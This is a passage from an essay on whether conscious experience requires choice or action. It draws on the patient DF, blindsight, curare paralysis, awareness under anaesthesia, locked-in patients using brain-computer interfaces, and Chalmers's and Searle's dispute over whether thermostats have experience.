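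Goodale and Milner replied that reaching for something that isn't there is pantomime, and they already knew that DF couldn't pantomime normally under some conditions. Their group then put an object of the same width behind the mirror on every trial while varying the width of the visible object. DF could no longer learn the visible object's width by touch, but her grip still varied with it. Whitwell, Milner and Goodale (2014), in *The Two Visual Systems Hypothesis*, concluded that she depends on touch no more than other people do. They also accepted that her grip is slightly worse than normal and that she has some damage to the dorsal stream. *Pointing in Visual Periphery* reports thinning of the cortex there on both sides. So DF isn't a clean case of one stream working without the other, but the constant-width experiment is good evidence against the claim that touch explains her success.

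An earlier experiment by Schenk matters more for the question of choice. *Sharing the World* reports that DF could say which of two dots was nearer to her finger but not which was nearer to a cross. She failed the second task whether she had to judge or move. Schenk inferred that she has trouble with the positions of things relative to one another, not with perception as such. If he is right, she can also use some of the information that guides her hand to answer a question, so that information isn't confined to a single output.

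A defender of the two-streams theory could say that DF answered by imagining that she was pointing, and there is some evidence that she uses such tricks. Chris Dijkerman and Milner found in 1997 that she could copy the tilt of a line moderately well, and she told them she did this by imagining herself drawing over the line. Her copying got worse when they made it difficult to imagine this. She had found an indirect way to use information that normally only guides her movements. This gave her a new output, but it is unclear whether it also made the line look tilted to her.

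Ramachandran and Hirstein also mention blindsight in their prediction. It follows damage to the primary visual cortex. Patients say they see nothing in part of their field of view, but when they have to guess where a light is or which way it is moving, they are right far more often than chance. The philosopher Ian Phillips argued in 2021 that these patients have conscious vision in the affected area, but so degraded and strange that they are reluctant to call it seeing.

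His argument relies on the difference between how well someone can detect a signal and how strong it must be before they say "yes". Suppose a signal in the brain varies randomly around zero with a standard deviation of one, and a light adds one unit to it. A cautious patient who says "yes" only when the signal exceeds 2.5 will report about 7% of the lights. But if the patient has to say which of two moments contained the light, and always picks the one with the stronger signal, they will be right about 76% of the time. The same faint signal can produce both results, so we don't need to suppose that seeing and guessing use different kinds of vision.

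Phillips also points out that some patients do report something, such as a feeling that an object has moved. Matthias Michel and Hakwan Lau replied in the same year that caution doesn't explain all of the findings taken together. They accepted that some patients are aware of some stimuli, but held that in other cases patients are clearly less aware than their ability to detect things would suggest. They also held that a person's experience can change when they become more or less ready to say "yes".

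I think the dispute is a reason not to rely much on blindsight, because its patients may have weak experiences, and such cases can't show what happens without experience. DF is harder to explain in Phillips's way. When she has to turn a card to match a slot, her answers are wrong, and they can't be merely cautious, because she has to hold the card at some angle.

### Choice, memory and report

If DF really has no experience of the slot's tilt, and the people in the saccade experiments didn't see the target jump, Ramachandran and Hirstein would say that the information guiding their hands was unconscious because it offered no choice. But that information also lasted only briefly and had no normal route to speech, and either of these might instead explain why it was unconscious.

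Memory is the easiest of these to set aside in DF's case. The slot stays in front of her while she tries to describe it, so her visual system can keep measuring the tilt. If the only problem were that each measurement faded after a second or two, she should be able to report the latest one. An experience may take time to form, and the dorsal stream may not keep its information that long, but the effect of a two-second delay is not evidence for this.

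A missing connection to report fits DF's injury better, because the damaged areas normally make shape available for naming and judgement. But if that is the whole explanation, her dorsal stream might produce an experience of tilt that she has no way to mention. Huxley saw no reason to believe that a frog's spinal cord has such an experience, and most people would say the same about the dorsal stream. The experiments can't test whether it does, because they measure only what DF, as a whole person, can tell us.

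The case for lack of choice is less direct. The dorsal stream's output varies, since DF's hand can turn to any angle, and it has more than one use. *The "What" and "How" of Pantomime Actions* notes that DF can grasp things, find her way through cluttered spaces and move her eyes accurately to a target. Ramachandran and Hirstein could treat each of these as a separate loop with a single use, but they would need a reason to divide up the dorsal stream and not the rest of the brain.

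Reports are also a problematic test of their second law, which requires flexible output. Saying "it's tilted to the left", pressing a button and holding up a card at the right angle are all flexible, deliberate responses. Researchers who count information as conscious only when someone can report it will therefore always find that conscious information has at least one flexible use, even if experience has nothing to do with choice. To separate experience from choice, they need people who can't respond in any way during an event but can say afterwards what it was like.

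## Experience in people who cannot act, and in imagined beings who never could

In 1947 the American anaesthetist Scott Smith let his colleagues paralyse him with curare, a drug that stops nerves from working the muscles. They gave him no anaesthetic, and they pumped air into his lungs because he could not breathe. When the drug wore off, he reported that he had been fully conscious throughout, and he described what people had said and done.

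For a time Smith could produce no output, so he had no choice of output, but he still experienced a great deal. People can therefore feel something at a moment when they have no choice of behaviour. A sceptic could object that his brain recorded everything unconsciously and that he experienced it only when he remembered it, but the same could be said of anyone's memory of yesterday. A weaker requirement may still hold, depending on which capacities paralysed people keep.

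### Awareness during surgery

Surgeons often need a patient's muscles to be slack, so anaesthetists give a muscle-blocking drug along with the anaesthetic. If the anaesthetic is too weak, the patient may be aware but unable to show it. *General Anesthesia* describes a way to check for this, the isolated forearm technique. Before giving the muscle-blocking drug, the anaesthetist inflates a cuff around the patient's upper arm. This keeps the drug out of the forearm, so a patient who is aware can still squeeze a hand when asked.

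In 2017 Robert Sanders and colleagues reported using the technique on 260 patients just after an anaesthetist had put a breathing tube into the windpipe. Twelve of them (4.6%) squeezed when asked, and five of the twelve squeezed again to signal pain. None of the patients questioned after surgery remembered anything. Younger patients responded more often. In 2023 Richard Lennertz and colleagues found a rate of 11% (37 of 338) among patients aged 18 to 40.

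The cuff leaves the patient with one output, so these patients were not completely paralysed when they showed that they were aware. But the cuff doesn't affect the brain, so in ordinary operations without one, a similar proportion of patients are presumably aware for a while and can't move at all.

### Locked-in syndrome

Some people are paralysed for years. *The challenge of controlling an auditory BCI* (Séguin, Maby and colleagues, 2024) attributes locked-in syndrome to damage to the pons, a part of the brainstem that carries commands from the brain to the muscles. Advanced amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which destroys the nerve cells that control the muscles, can leave people in the same state.

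Most locked-in people can still move their eyes or blink. The French journalist Jean-Dominique Bauby dictated a book in the 1990s by blinking his left eye when an assistant reached the letter he wanted. An eyelid, like a heater, has only two states, but Bauby could use his to say anything he liked. He therefore had open-ended output in Ramachandran and Hirstein's sense, and his case is consistent with their second law.

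Complete locked-in syndrome, in which the eye muscles fail too, is a much better test, but Séguin and colleagues point out that it makes consciousness impossible even to detect. A doctor at the bedside can't tell a patient who is wide awake from one who feels nothing.

### Following instructions without moving

Brain scans can sometimes reveal awareness that doctors can't see at the bedside. *Recovery of consciousness after acute brain injury* describes the best-known case, which Adrian Owen and colleagues reported in 2006. A 23-year-old woman was still in a vegetative state five months after a brain injury. People in this state open their eyes at times but show no sign of awareness. Owen's team told her to imagine playing tennis and then to imagine walking through her home, while a functional MRI (fMRI) scanner tracked blood flow in her brain. Each instruction produced its own pattern of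 activity, much like the patterns in healthy volunteers.

Bodien, Allanson and colleagues (2024), in *Cognitive Motor Dissociation in Disorders of Consciousness*, tested 353 adults at six centres with fMRI, EEG (a scalp recording of the brain's electrical activity) or both. Of the 241 who did not follow instructions at the bedside, 60 (25%) followed instructions such as "imagine opening and closing your hand" in at least one of the brain tests. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* gives a figure of 10% from the first large study.

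Just over half of the 60 showed some outward signs of awareness, such as following a moving object with their eyes. Based on the percentages that Bodien and colleagues report, about 28 of the 60 had a diagnosis of coma or vegetative state. The study included roughly 140 patients with those diagnoses, so this is about one in five. *Can she hear me?*, an article from May 2026, gives "up to 1 in 4" for unresponsive patients with the vegetative diagnosis, which is a little too high if it comes from this study.

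The rate also varied from 2% at one centre to 45% at another, probably because the centres used different tests and recruited different patients. Failing a brain test is weak evidence that someone is unaware, because only 43 (38%) of the 112 patients who did follow instructions or speak at the bedside passed one. To pass, a patient has to understand the instruction, remember it and keep up the mental effort for minutes.

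Passing is much better evidence. *Uncovering Consciousness in Unresponsive ICU Patients* distinguishes patients who follow instructions from those whose brains process speech without any evidence that they do so consciously. Hearing the word "tennis" might activate language areas automatically, but it is harder to see how someone who experiences nothing could keep imagining a game on request. The woman in Owen's scanner was presumably already conscious before researchers found a way to measure what she was doing.

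Patients who cannot act but can imagine playing tennis on request are evidence that consciousness doesn't require a choice of *behaviour*, but they aren't evidence that people with no choice of any kind have experiences, because these patients could have ignored the request.

### Whether thought dies out when wishes have no effect

Someone who thinks experience requires choice could reply that all these people once acted. Smith had acted a few minutes earlier, and the patients had acted for years before their injuries. Perhaps experience needs a history of choosing, even if it can continue for a while after a person can no longer choose.

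This reply is weak because the past can affect what people feel now only through what it has left in their brains. If a brain is now in the right state, how it got there shouldn't matter. But a related idea predicts that a mind without effects will gradually fade, which researchers can test.

In 2008 Andrea Kübler and Niels Birbaumer reviewed 35 severely ill patients, most of them with ALS, who had trained with brain-computer interfaces. These devices turn brain activity into computer signals, so a person can answer questions without moving. None of the seven completely locked-in patients learned to answer yes or no. Among the others, more severe paralysis didn't go with worse performance, so the difficulty seemed to begin when patients lost their last movement.

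Kübler and Birbaumer suggested that the patients' goal-directed thinking had died out through what learning researchers call "extinction", in which a learned response fades when it no longer brings any reward. A rat that has learned to press a lever for food, for example, will eventually stop if no food comes. If wishing works the same way, a person whose wishes never have any effect may stop forming them. In *Your Thoughts are (were) Free!* (2024), Birbaumer still argues that a motor theory of thinking, combined with learning theory, may explain why these interfaces succeed or fail.

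Seven patients is a small sample, and there are other explanations for their failure. ALS can damage parts of the brain involved in thinking, and completely locked-in patients often have irregular sleep. Some can't see well because their corneas have dried out. Even if goal-directed thought did stop, experience might continue, since a person who no longer wanted anything could still hear sounds.

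Two studies also suggest that such thinking can survive. *Conditional associative learning examined in a paralyzed patient with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis* reports on a late-stage patient who was slow to learn new associations but eventually grouped the items as healthy people do. *Long-term use of a neural prosthesis in progressive paralysis* followed three people with late-stage ALS for 27 months. They controlled a device through their brains' responses to flickering green and blue lights, with a median accuracy of 83.3%. One of them lost all voluntary movement during the study but kept operating the device and used it to answer yes/no questions.

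The most detailed evidence comes from a man with ALS who received a brain implant. *Spelling interface using intracortical signals in a completely locked-in patient* (Chaudhary, Vlachos and colleagues, 2022) reports that he last communicated with his eyes in February 2019. In March, surgeons placed two sets of 64 tiny electrodes in areas of his brain that control movement. For almost three months, the researchers asked him to try to move his hand, tongue or foot, or to imagine doing so, but found no consistent signal.

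On day 86 they began trying feedback. A computer converted the firing of a few neurons into a tone, and he tried to raise or lower its pitch to match a target. This was a closed loop, since he heard the tone change as he adjusted the brain activity that controlled it. A high tone then stood for "yes" and a low one for "no", and from day 106 he could use these to pick letters as a synthesised voice read them out. He managed about one character a minute. He used the speller on 107 days and produced intelligible text on 44 of them.

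Many of his messages were about his care, such as the position of his head. He also asked for goulash soup, a loud album by the band Tool and, on several days, a beer. He asked his four-year-old son whether he would like to watch Disney's *Robin Hood*. We would not expect such messages from someone who no longer had wishes.

Readers have reason to be careful with the study, because an earlier one by Birbaumer and Ujwal Chaudhary was disputed. In 2017 their group reported that four completely locked-in patients could answer yes/no questions through changes in brain blood flow, measured from outside the skull. Martin Spüler, a computer scientist, reanalysed the data and found no evidence that the patients had communicated. In 2019 the German Research Foundation found both men guilty of scientific misconduct, partly because their data were incomplete, and *PLOS Biology* retracted the paper.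 Birbaumer continued to defend the work.

The implant study also has weaknesses. The three people who judged whether the messages were intelligible, for example, were among its authors. But it is much harder to spell sentences by luck than to get most of a series of yes/no answers right. On his first three days with the speller, the man correctly spelled his own name, his son's and his wife's. The speller offered 30 options at each step, so if every option were equally likely, random selection would produce a particular five-letter name about once in 24 million attempts.

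A bigger problem with using the study against Kübler and Birbaumer is that the man had been cut off for only four or five months when he began to spell, which may be too short for extinction. Chaudhary and colleagues also acknowledge that more sensitive measurements might have found some remaining muscle control. Since he succeeded only when he could hear the effects of his own brain activity, Birbaumer may be partly right about the importance of feedback. The study gives good reason to doubt that thought dies out as soon as a person loses their last movement, but we still don't know what happens after ten years.

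### The Weather Watchers

No real patient can show whether a being that had *never* acted could have experiences. A baby born unable to move anything might be such a being, but could not tell us. In *Mental Reality* (1994), the philosopher Galen Strawson imagined the Weather Watchers, intelligent creatures rooted to the ground of their planet and deeply interested in the local weather. They have sensations, thoughts and hopes, and may want the sun to come out. But their bodies can't produce any behaviour, and they aren't even disposed to behave.

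Hilary Putnam had earlier imagined "super-spartans", who feel terrible pain but suppress every involuntary sign of it. They may mention the pain, but only in a calm and pleasant voice. Their case shows that pain doesn't have to produce wincing, but not that pain is possible without choice, because super-spartans, unlike the Weather Watchers, have reactions to suppress and choose to suppress them.

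Strawson was mainly arguing about desire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on desire describes a simple theory on which to have a desire is just to be disposed to act in certain ways. Someone who wants tea, for instance, is disposed to put the kettle on. If the Weather Watchers are possible, this theory is false. Roughley, in *Wanting and Affect*, agrees with Strawson about that and adds the example of a mother who wants her child to apologise without being told to. Part of what she wants is to do nothing to bring the apology about.

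Defenders of the theory could say that the Weather Watchers would act if they had legs. Milligan (2007), in *Whimsical Desires*, explains why Strawson rejects this reply. Certain conditions would trigger a disposition, but they can't include turning the thing that has it into an agent. Otherwise a heap of the right chemicals would be disposed to applaud at the opera, because it would applaud if someone assembled it into an opera lover. Milligan thinks that paralysed people, by contrast, are still agents, and that their situation is frustrating partly because they have dispositions that don't lead to action.

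So Smith and the patients count against the claim that experience requires an ability to act, but not against the claim that it requires a disposition to act. Smith would have sat up if the curare had worn off. The Weather Watchers would be a counterexample to both claims, if such creatures are possible.

Strawson assumes that the Weather Watchers are possible. Someone who defines pain or hope partly by its effects on behaviour will say that they are as impossible as a married bachelor. In another chapter of the book, Strawson defines a mental being as one capable of experience, and admits that he is "expounding an intuition, not offering an argument". The Weather Watchers will persuade people who already share the intuition that what an experience is like is separate from what it leads to.

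Strawson holds that wanting is more closely connected with pleasure than with action. Roughley replies that we can just as easily imagine "Disaffected Weather Watchers", who set standards for the weather and note whether it meets them, but feel no pleasure or displeasure either way. He argues that if imagining a Weather Watcher shows that wanting doesn't need action, then imagining a disaffected one shows that it doesn't need pleasure either. He may well be right about wanting. But a disaffected Weather Watcher that has also lost its other sensations does little more than a thermostat, except that it has beliefs in a fuller sense, and it isn't obvious that we are still imagining an experience.

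The Weather Watchers also can't refute Ramachandran and Hirstein's second law, which they proposed as a scientific conjecture about which processes have qualia. Being able to imagine water boiling at 50 °C at sea level doesn't show that it does. Imaginary creatures show at most that the law isn't true by definition.

### Choosing what to attend to

A better reply is that paralysed people still have choices, because they can decide what to think about. Smith could listen to one voice and ignore another. The people who used the flickering lights did something similar when they selected an answer, and the woman in Owen's scanner imagined tennis or her home as instructed. The Weather Watchers could presumably choose between thinking about clouds and thinking about wind.

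This fits all the cases, but it was bound to fit the brain tests, because a patient can pass them only by doing something deliberate. The tests will miss any patients who can feel but can no longer direct their thoughts. Evidence from people who follow instructions therefore can't show that experience always comes with inward choice.

People may also have less inward choice than they think. *Strawson's Case for Mental Passivity* (Seli, 2017) discusses Strawson's later argument that relatively few mental events are actions. In Strawson's view, people can prepare their minds to receive a thought, but they don't intentionally control the decisions, judgements and ideas that result.

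Experience also often seems to come before any inward choice. Someone who wakes to a loud bang hears it before deciding whether to pay attention. A defender could say that the person had the ability to direct their attention but no time to use it. But then the experience would depend on an option the person didn't take, and it is disputed whether unused options can matter to experience, just as it is disputed whether neurons that could fire but stay silent can.

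### From outward to internal output

The best reply is that the output that matters is internal. A sensation has the right kind of output if it is available to the processes that plan and decide, whether or not they can move anything. Curare acts where the nerves meet the muscles, so what Smith heard could still reach those processes, even though no plan could reach his muscles.

This gives plausible results for all the cases above. The signal that narrows the pupil mostly serves that one task, while a sound Smith heard could contribute to many different plans. Patients who imagine tennis when asked must be passing the instruction to something that can act on it. Even the Weather Watchers pass, because they think about the weather and hope it will change.

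However, this thesis differs from the one about choice, which held that a thermostat feels nothing because it can only turn a heater on or off. If only internal output counts, the number of things the thermostat can do to the house no longer matters. It could also control the lights, the blinds and the kettle, with a different combination for every half-degree, and still have no process that plans. Cutting every nerve to a person's muscles would remove all their outward options but leave the planning intact.

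Smith's planning could also follow a fixed response rule. Even if his memories and the sounds in the room together determined all his thoughts, he could still hear those sounds under the revised thesis.

The revised thesis is also harder to test. Researchers can count the ways a bee uses a remembered feeding place by watching her, but to count internal outputs they must look inside her brain and identify which processes are planning or deciding. The test is circular if only conscious decisions count. If weighing heat against sugar is enough, then both the bees at the heated feeders and a heating controller that weighs warmth against the price of electricity pass.

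A thermostat also has internal outputs. Its sensor passes a reading to the controller, and its stored bit affects the next comparison. To exclude thermostats, a defender of the revised thesis has to explain why comparing a reading with a set point doesn't count as a very simple way of deciding.

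## The case that a thermostat has some experience

The philosopher David Chalmers doubts that anyone has a good reason to rule out experience in thermostats. Dan Lloyd had used simple artificial neural networks to study consciousness. In *Commentary on Dan Lloyd, "What is it Like to Be a Net?"*, Chalmers replied that if a network with a few units can teach us about consciousness, we should be willing to consider even simpler systems, such as thermostats. Like a network, a thermostat takes an input, transforms it and produces an output. It also distinguishes hot from cold, a difference that people care about.

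Lloyd conceded that the neural network NETtalk has no experience and called it only a model of experience. Chalmers found it harder to believe that NETtalk models experience than that it has experience. He argued that a model has to explain something, and nothing in the network explains why any process should feel like anything. He thought a larger network would have the same problem.

### From people down to thermostats

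Chalmers looked for a capacity that experience plausibly needs and that people have but simpler creatures lack. Dogs and cats can't report their experiences, but it seems reasonable to think they have them. They may also be unable to think about their own minds, but even people seem to experience the edges of their visual field without thinking about the experience. Mice and flies may have no concept of self, but it is hard to say why experience should require one.

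He also rejected complexity as an answer by itself. Living things have to be complex, but only because adapting and reproducing take complicated machinery. If experience needs complexity too, it must be because complexity makes something else possible, and nobody has agreed on what that is. The most essential feature of human colour vision seemed to him to be that it makes certain distinctions and lets the overall system use them to control behaviour. A thermostat does a very simple version of this.

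In *The Conscious Mind*, Chalmers (1996) considered simpler and simpler animals, from mice through lizards and fish to slugs. A mouse can tell many things apart, so its experience probably contains many distinctions, and a slug's probably contains fewer. If experience disappeared at some point on this scale while perception continued, either it would go from complex to nothing in one step, or some animals would have much simpler experiences than their perception suggests. Chalmers thought it at least as natural to suppose that experience and perception get simpler together, until both reach their simplest form in something like a thermostat.

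He rejected the objection that we understand thermostats too well to find any room in them for experience. Someone who understood every process in a brain could also explain all its behaviour without mentioning experience, yet brains have experience.

### Does the descent have to reach the bottom?

A boundary can exist even if nobody can say where it is. Some men are bald and others aren't, though no exact number of hairs separates them. Chalmers replied that baldness has no exact boundary because the word is vague, but that it is hard to see how it could be vague whether a system has any experience. Experience would have to appear suddenly at some number of parts, and any particular number seems arbitrary.

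Some thresholds in nature look arbitrary until someone finds the reason for them. A bare sphere of uranium-235 can sustain a chain reaction at about 52 kilograms, and a slightly smaller one can't. The number depends on how many neutrons escape through the surface instead of splitting another atom. Chalmers could reply that this threshold follows from simpler laws, whereas he takes experience to be fundamental. But the laws that connect experience to physical processes might still apply only to systems with a certain property. He also allowed that simple systems might have only "protophenomenal" properties, which are not experiences but can combine to form them. In that case experience could appear gradually, and a thermostat might have none.

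The same reasoning works in the other direction, as James said of all arguments from continuity. Someone who is sure that a thermostat feels nothing could move up in small steps and conclude that people feel nothing. Since people do feel things, small steps alone can't settle whether a thermostat does. Chalmers's last step, from slugs to thermostats by way of "simple neural networks", also isn't small, because a sea slug has roughly 20,000 nerve cells, learns from experience and keeps its own body working.

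Chalmers challenged anyone who finds the idea of a conscious thermostat crazy to say what the thermostat lacks. He could see no missing property that was *obviously* required for consciousness. But a required property could be missing even if we can't name it. For centuries people knew that magnets attract iron and not copper without knowing what iron had that copper lacked. They could test copper with a magnet, but we have no such test for consciousness in a thermostat, so the question remains open.

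In the experiments on reaching, a process made a distinction and used it to control behaviour, although the person apparently didn't experience it. Chalmers could point out that the information steering the hand never reached the overall system. In a thermostat, however, there is nothing else for the information to reach. We can describe the thermostat either as a whole creature with a tiny mind, in which all information is available to the whole system, or as an isolated loop, like the one that steers the hand but with no creature around it. Considering simpler and simpler creatures, from people down to slugs, makes the first description seem natural but doesn't show that it is right.

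### Information with a physical and a felt aspect

Chalmers also had a more general reason to take thermostats seriously, which he called the double-aspect principle. It uses the mathematician Claude Shannon's idea of information, in which a state carries information because it is one of several possible states, whether or not it means anything. One of *n* possible states carries log₂ *n* bits.

Chalmers identified information in a physical object by looking for what the anthropologist Gregory Bateson called a difference that makes a difference. A light switch can sit at countless angles, but each one leaves the light either on or off. In terms of its effect on the light, the switch therefore has two states and carries one bit.

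Experiences have a structure of this kind too. Colours differ along three dimensions, so each colour experience has a place in a three-dimensional space. Something in the brain must have the same structure, because people can sort and compare colours by those differences. Chalmers proposed that the structure of the experience and the structure in the brain are two aspects of the same information. On his view, whenever an experience has a certain information structure, the brain has it too, and at least some of the information in physical systems is accompanied by an experience with the same structure.

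Chalmers applied this principle to a thermostat with three states, one that leads to heating, one that leads to cooling and one that leads to neither. Its state carries log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of information. If the principle covers thermostats, the device has three different simple experiences. Chalmers compared them to seeing only black, only white or only grey, but said even this was too rich, because a field of grey has a spatial layout and grey lies between the other two. A device with two states would have only two different experiences, and we could say nothing more about them. In particular, we would have no reason to think that one felt warm and the other cold.

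A switch stuck on can affect the heater in only one way, so it gives the heater no information (log₂ 1 = 0), and the double-aspect principle gives no reason to expect an experience there. A working thermostat does carry information, even if a fixed rule determines its every response. The principle therefore requires that the state could have been different, but it doesn't require a choice of output.

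Chalmers's main argument for the principle starts from how people describe experience. Someone looking at a tomato has no direct access to wavelengths of light or to the firing of nerve cells. The parts of the brain that produce speech receive only the colour's place among the other colours. We would expect such a system to say that red and green are just different and to be unable to explain how, which is roughly what people say. Chalmers suggested that if information explains why people describe experience this way, experience may also depend on information. This is a reasonable guess about people, but it gives little reason to think thermostats have experience, because they don't describe anything.

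### Which information belongs to the thermostat?

The number of states a thermostat has, like its number of outputs, depends on which of its effects we consider. In the 20 °C device, the switch has two states that affect the heater differently. The sensor has three that affect the switch differently (below, inside and above the gap). If the box also has a display that shows tenths of a degree from 10 to 30, the sensor has 201 states that affect the display differently.

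If every kind of information has its own experience, this thermostat has at least three sets of experiences and probably many more. Chalmers saw this problem and said that a thermostat, unlike a rock, has one standard set of states, because people pick it out as an information-processing system. But people pick it out that way because they want warm houses, and it would be strange if their purposes determined what the thermostat felt.

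The same problem arises inside a head, where slightly different ways of dividing up the brain's activity would give many slightly different subjects. Chalmers found this harder to accept than experience in thermostats, and he considered restricting the principle. Perhaps information has a felt aspect only if the system amplifies it into large effects, or only if it takes part in some active process. He didn't know whether a thermostat could have experience while it stayed in one state, but he noted an intuition that experience needs some activity. If it does, a thermostat that kept the heater on all winter might feel nothing until it switched the heater off.

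### Searle's objection

Searle (1997) reviewed Chalmers's book in *Consciousness & the Philosophers* and called the idea that everything is conscious the book's most absurd result. He argued that brains cause consciousness through specific biological processes, so anything else that causes it must have causal powers at least equal to the minimum that brains need. In his view, the thermostat on his wall "does not have enough structure even to be a remote candidate" for consciousness.

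Searle added that the word "thermostat" doesn't name a kind of physical object. One thermostat is a strip of two metals, another uses mercury, and a person who watched a thermometer and worked the furnace by hand would do the same job. If experience depends on what a thing is made of, thermostats share nothing that could produce it.

In an exchange of letters, *'Consciousness and the Philosophers'* (Chalmers and Searle, 1997), Chalmers answered that it was trivial to say a conscious system needs the power to produce consciousness. He said the dispute was over whether a thermostat has enough structure, and that Searle had given no argument about this. Searle replied that people lose consciousness when an anaesthetic or a blow to the head disrupts certain brain processes and regain it when some of those processes resume, and that thermostats have nothing like these processes.

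Searle's evidence is better than Chalmers allowed. Plenty of information still passes through an unconscious person's body, including the signals that narrow the pupils. This suggests that the person's experience requires more than information, which is a reason to restrict the double-aspect principle. But it doesn't establish what the restriction is, so it can't show that thermostats fail to meet it. Someone who accepted the unrestricted principle could also say that the processes that continue during unconsciousness have experiences of their own, which nobody can report.

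Searle also claimed that information exists only relative to an observer. Tree rings carry information about a tree's age only for someone who can read them, and something is a thermostat only to someone who can use it as one. Without observers, he said, everything contains information and the idea is empty. Chalmers replied that everything has mass too, but the idea of mass isn't empty, because different things have different amounts of it. I think he is right about this. The switch's position affects the heater regardless of how anyone interprets it. But which of the thermostat's many information states count as its own may depend on an observer, and the comparison with mass doesn't help with that.

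Searle described Chalmers as explicitly committed to consciousness everywhere, but Chalmers said he was agnostic. The book supports Chalmers, since his principle, as first stated, covers only "at least some" physical information. Chalmers warned that the ideas in that chapter were the most likely in the book to be entirely wrong, and he later repeated that the double-aspect view was more likely wrong than right. Still, he suspected that the principle needed some restriction and that thermostats might have experience even with it.

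### Networks of two to nine neurons

Many scientific theories of consciousness name a particular brain process that makes a system conscious. Herzog, Esfeld and Gerstner (2007) pointed out in *Consciousness & the small network argument* that a handful of neurons can carry out most of these processes, so the theories may not supply the restriction that Chalmers was looking for.

| Proposed basis of consciousness | A small network that has it |
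|---|---|
| Recurrent processing, in which signals travel back as well as forward | Two neurons connected to each other |
| A loop between perception and action | Two neurons, one sensing temperature and one switching a heater |
| Neurons firing in synchrony | Three interconnected neurons |
| Competition that settles into a stable, self-reinforcing state | Seven neurons: three that compete, three that supply input and one that sets how close a match must be |
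| Clusters with loose connections to each other and many internal states | Nine neurons in three groups of three |

The second network is a thermostat. An electronic thermostat that stores its bit through internal feedback also has a simple kind of recurrent processing, so it meets two of these conditions.

Each neuron in the nine-neuron network can be in any of 2*ᵖ* states, which *p* bits describe. The three neurons in a group agree on the first bit by majority vote in 100 milliseconds, and each later bit takes half as long as the one before. The total time is 200 × (1 − 1/2*ᵖ*) milliseconds, which is always less than 200. With ten bits, the group settles on one of 1,024 states in 199.8 milliseconds. Real neurons couldn't do this, because the tenth vote would take only a fifth of a millisecond and a single nerve impulse lasts about one millisecond. But a theory that mentions only the pattern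 of activity gives no grounds for objecting to impossibly fast neurons.

A theorist who doesn't want to call these networks conscious has to add a further requirement for consciousness, and Herzog and colleagues considered the usual suggestions. Attention can be built in with one extra input from a second small group of neurons. Cognition doesn't help much, since a pocket calculator finds the square root of 2 better than most people. Size alone isn't enough either, because ten billion neurons in a row, each connected only to its neighbours, seem no more likely to be conscious than three.

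The alternative is to accept that tiny networks have a tiny amount of consciousness, as the neuroscientist Victor Lamme does for recurrent processing. Integrated information theory (IIT) has the same consequence. A reply to Searle in The New York Review of Books described it as "a bit of consciousness" in some simple mechanisms. Herzog and colleagues objected that this makes it unclear how to count minds. If two separate three-neuron networks each have an experience and someone connects them, there might be one experience, two, or several new ones. A brain contains a huge number of small loops, so anyone who accepts tiny minds has to explain why a person seems to have only one mind.

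Herzog and colleagues concluded that the existing theories were incomplete. Chalmers had made much the same observation, that simple systems can have the features that seem to matter for consciousness, but concluded that simple systems might be conscious. Lewes and Huxley disagreed about the brainless frog in a similar way. The small network argument assumes that the networks feel nothing, so we can't use it to decide which conclusion is right. It does show that these three claims can't all be true: that a certain process is enough for consciousness, that a few neurons can carry out that process, and that a few neurons are never conscious.

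Some theories avoid the problem because they never claimed that their process was enough for consciousness. Stephen Grossberg, who developed the theory about stable states, held that all conscious states are of this kind but did not claim that every such state is conscious. The theory can take a living, waking brain for granted when a researcher only wants to know why a person consciously sees one flash and misses another. But it can't be applied to thermostats until someone works out what the brain was contributing.

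### The thermostat as a standard negative example

A thermostat is a popular choice when researchers testing a method for detecting consciousness need an example of something that isn't conscious. *From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) uses one to check a method designed mainly for artificial intelligence. It lists 37 indicators of consciousness in five groups, covering behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the maintenance of a living body and interaction with the surroundings. A statistical model turns the indicators into a probability for each group and averages the five.

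A healthy adult has all 37 indicators and gets a probability of 1.000. A thermostat gets two indicators, "with considerable charity", for scaling its responses appropriately and for regulating something like a body's internal state, and its probability is 0.000. The paper says the method passes its "face validity" checks at both ends of the scale, meaning it gives the answers people would expect.

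The check on people is better than the check on thermostats. We know independently of the method that people are conscious, so a low score for a person would show that the method was faulty. We have no such independent knowledge about thermostats. If the method had given the thermostat 0.3, Chandaria and colleagues would presumably have blamed the method. A check that could never have counted against the belief that thermostats feel nothing can't be evidence for that belief.

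The verdict on thermostats also affects an earlier step, the choice of the model's settings. Each indicator needs a false positive rate, which is how often it appears in systems that lack whatever is enough for consciousness. To estimate that rate, someone must first decide which systems those are. If thermostats are among them, feedback control is common in unconscious systems and therefore a poor sign of consciousness. It would be a better sign if thermostats had some experience.

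The three zeros also deserve little weight, because the model treats the indicators within a group as separate pieces of evidence. The computational group has seven, including a model of the world, a model of oneself and the monitoring of one's own thinking, and a thermostat has none of them. Suppose, for illustration, that each of the seven is three times as likely to be missing from an unconscious system as from a conscious one. The seven absences then multiply the odds against consciousness by 3⁷, or 2,187, which lowers a starting probability of 0.5 to about 0.00046, or 0.000 when rounded to three decimal places. But a system too simple to have one of these features will usually lack the others. If the seven absences amount to a single piece of evidence, the probability falls only to 0.25.

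Chandaria and colleagues themselves warn that an indicator shouldn't count against a system to which it doesn't apply, and that figures based on people may not suit very different systems. Both warnings apply to the thermostat, for which failing a conversation test would mean little.

The model also assigns no probability to Chalmers's possibility, because its users divide all their confidence among the five groups, and each group requires much more than information. Someone who gave the unrestricted double-aspect principle even a 1% chance of being true would have to give the thermostat at least a 1% chance of having some experience. That figure may be too high, but the model can't be used to show this, because it assumes the principle is false.

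A more informative approach would be to propose a condition for experience and then check whether a thermostat meets it. *We Built a Mirror and Mistook It for a Mind* (Khadangi, 2026) proposes one called causal liability. A system meets it if a single continuing physical process makes its own distinctions, those distinctions limit what the process can do later, and the same process is itself bound by those limits and can't pass them on to anything else. Khadangi conjectures that this condition is necessary and sufficient for the most basic kind of experience. His experiments on language models test whether researchers can measure such features, and he says they provide no evidence about experience itself.

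An ordinary thermostat seems to fail as a candidate for experience. The householder chooses the set point, so it is doubtful that the distinction between too cold and too warm is the device's own. Its stored bit limits what it does next only while the temperature is between the two thresholds. A replacement with the same settings and stored bit would behave exactly as the original would have.

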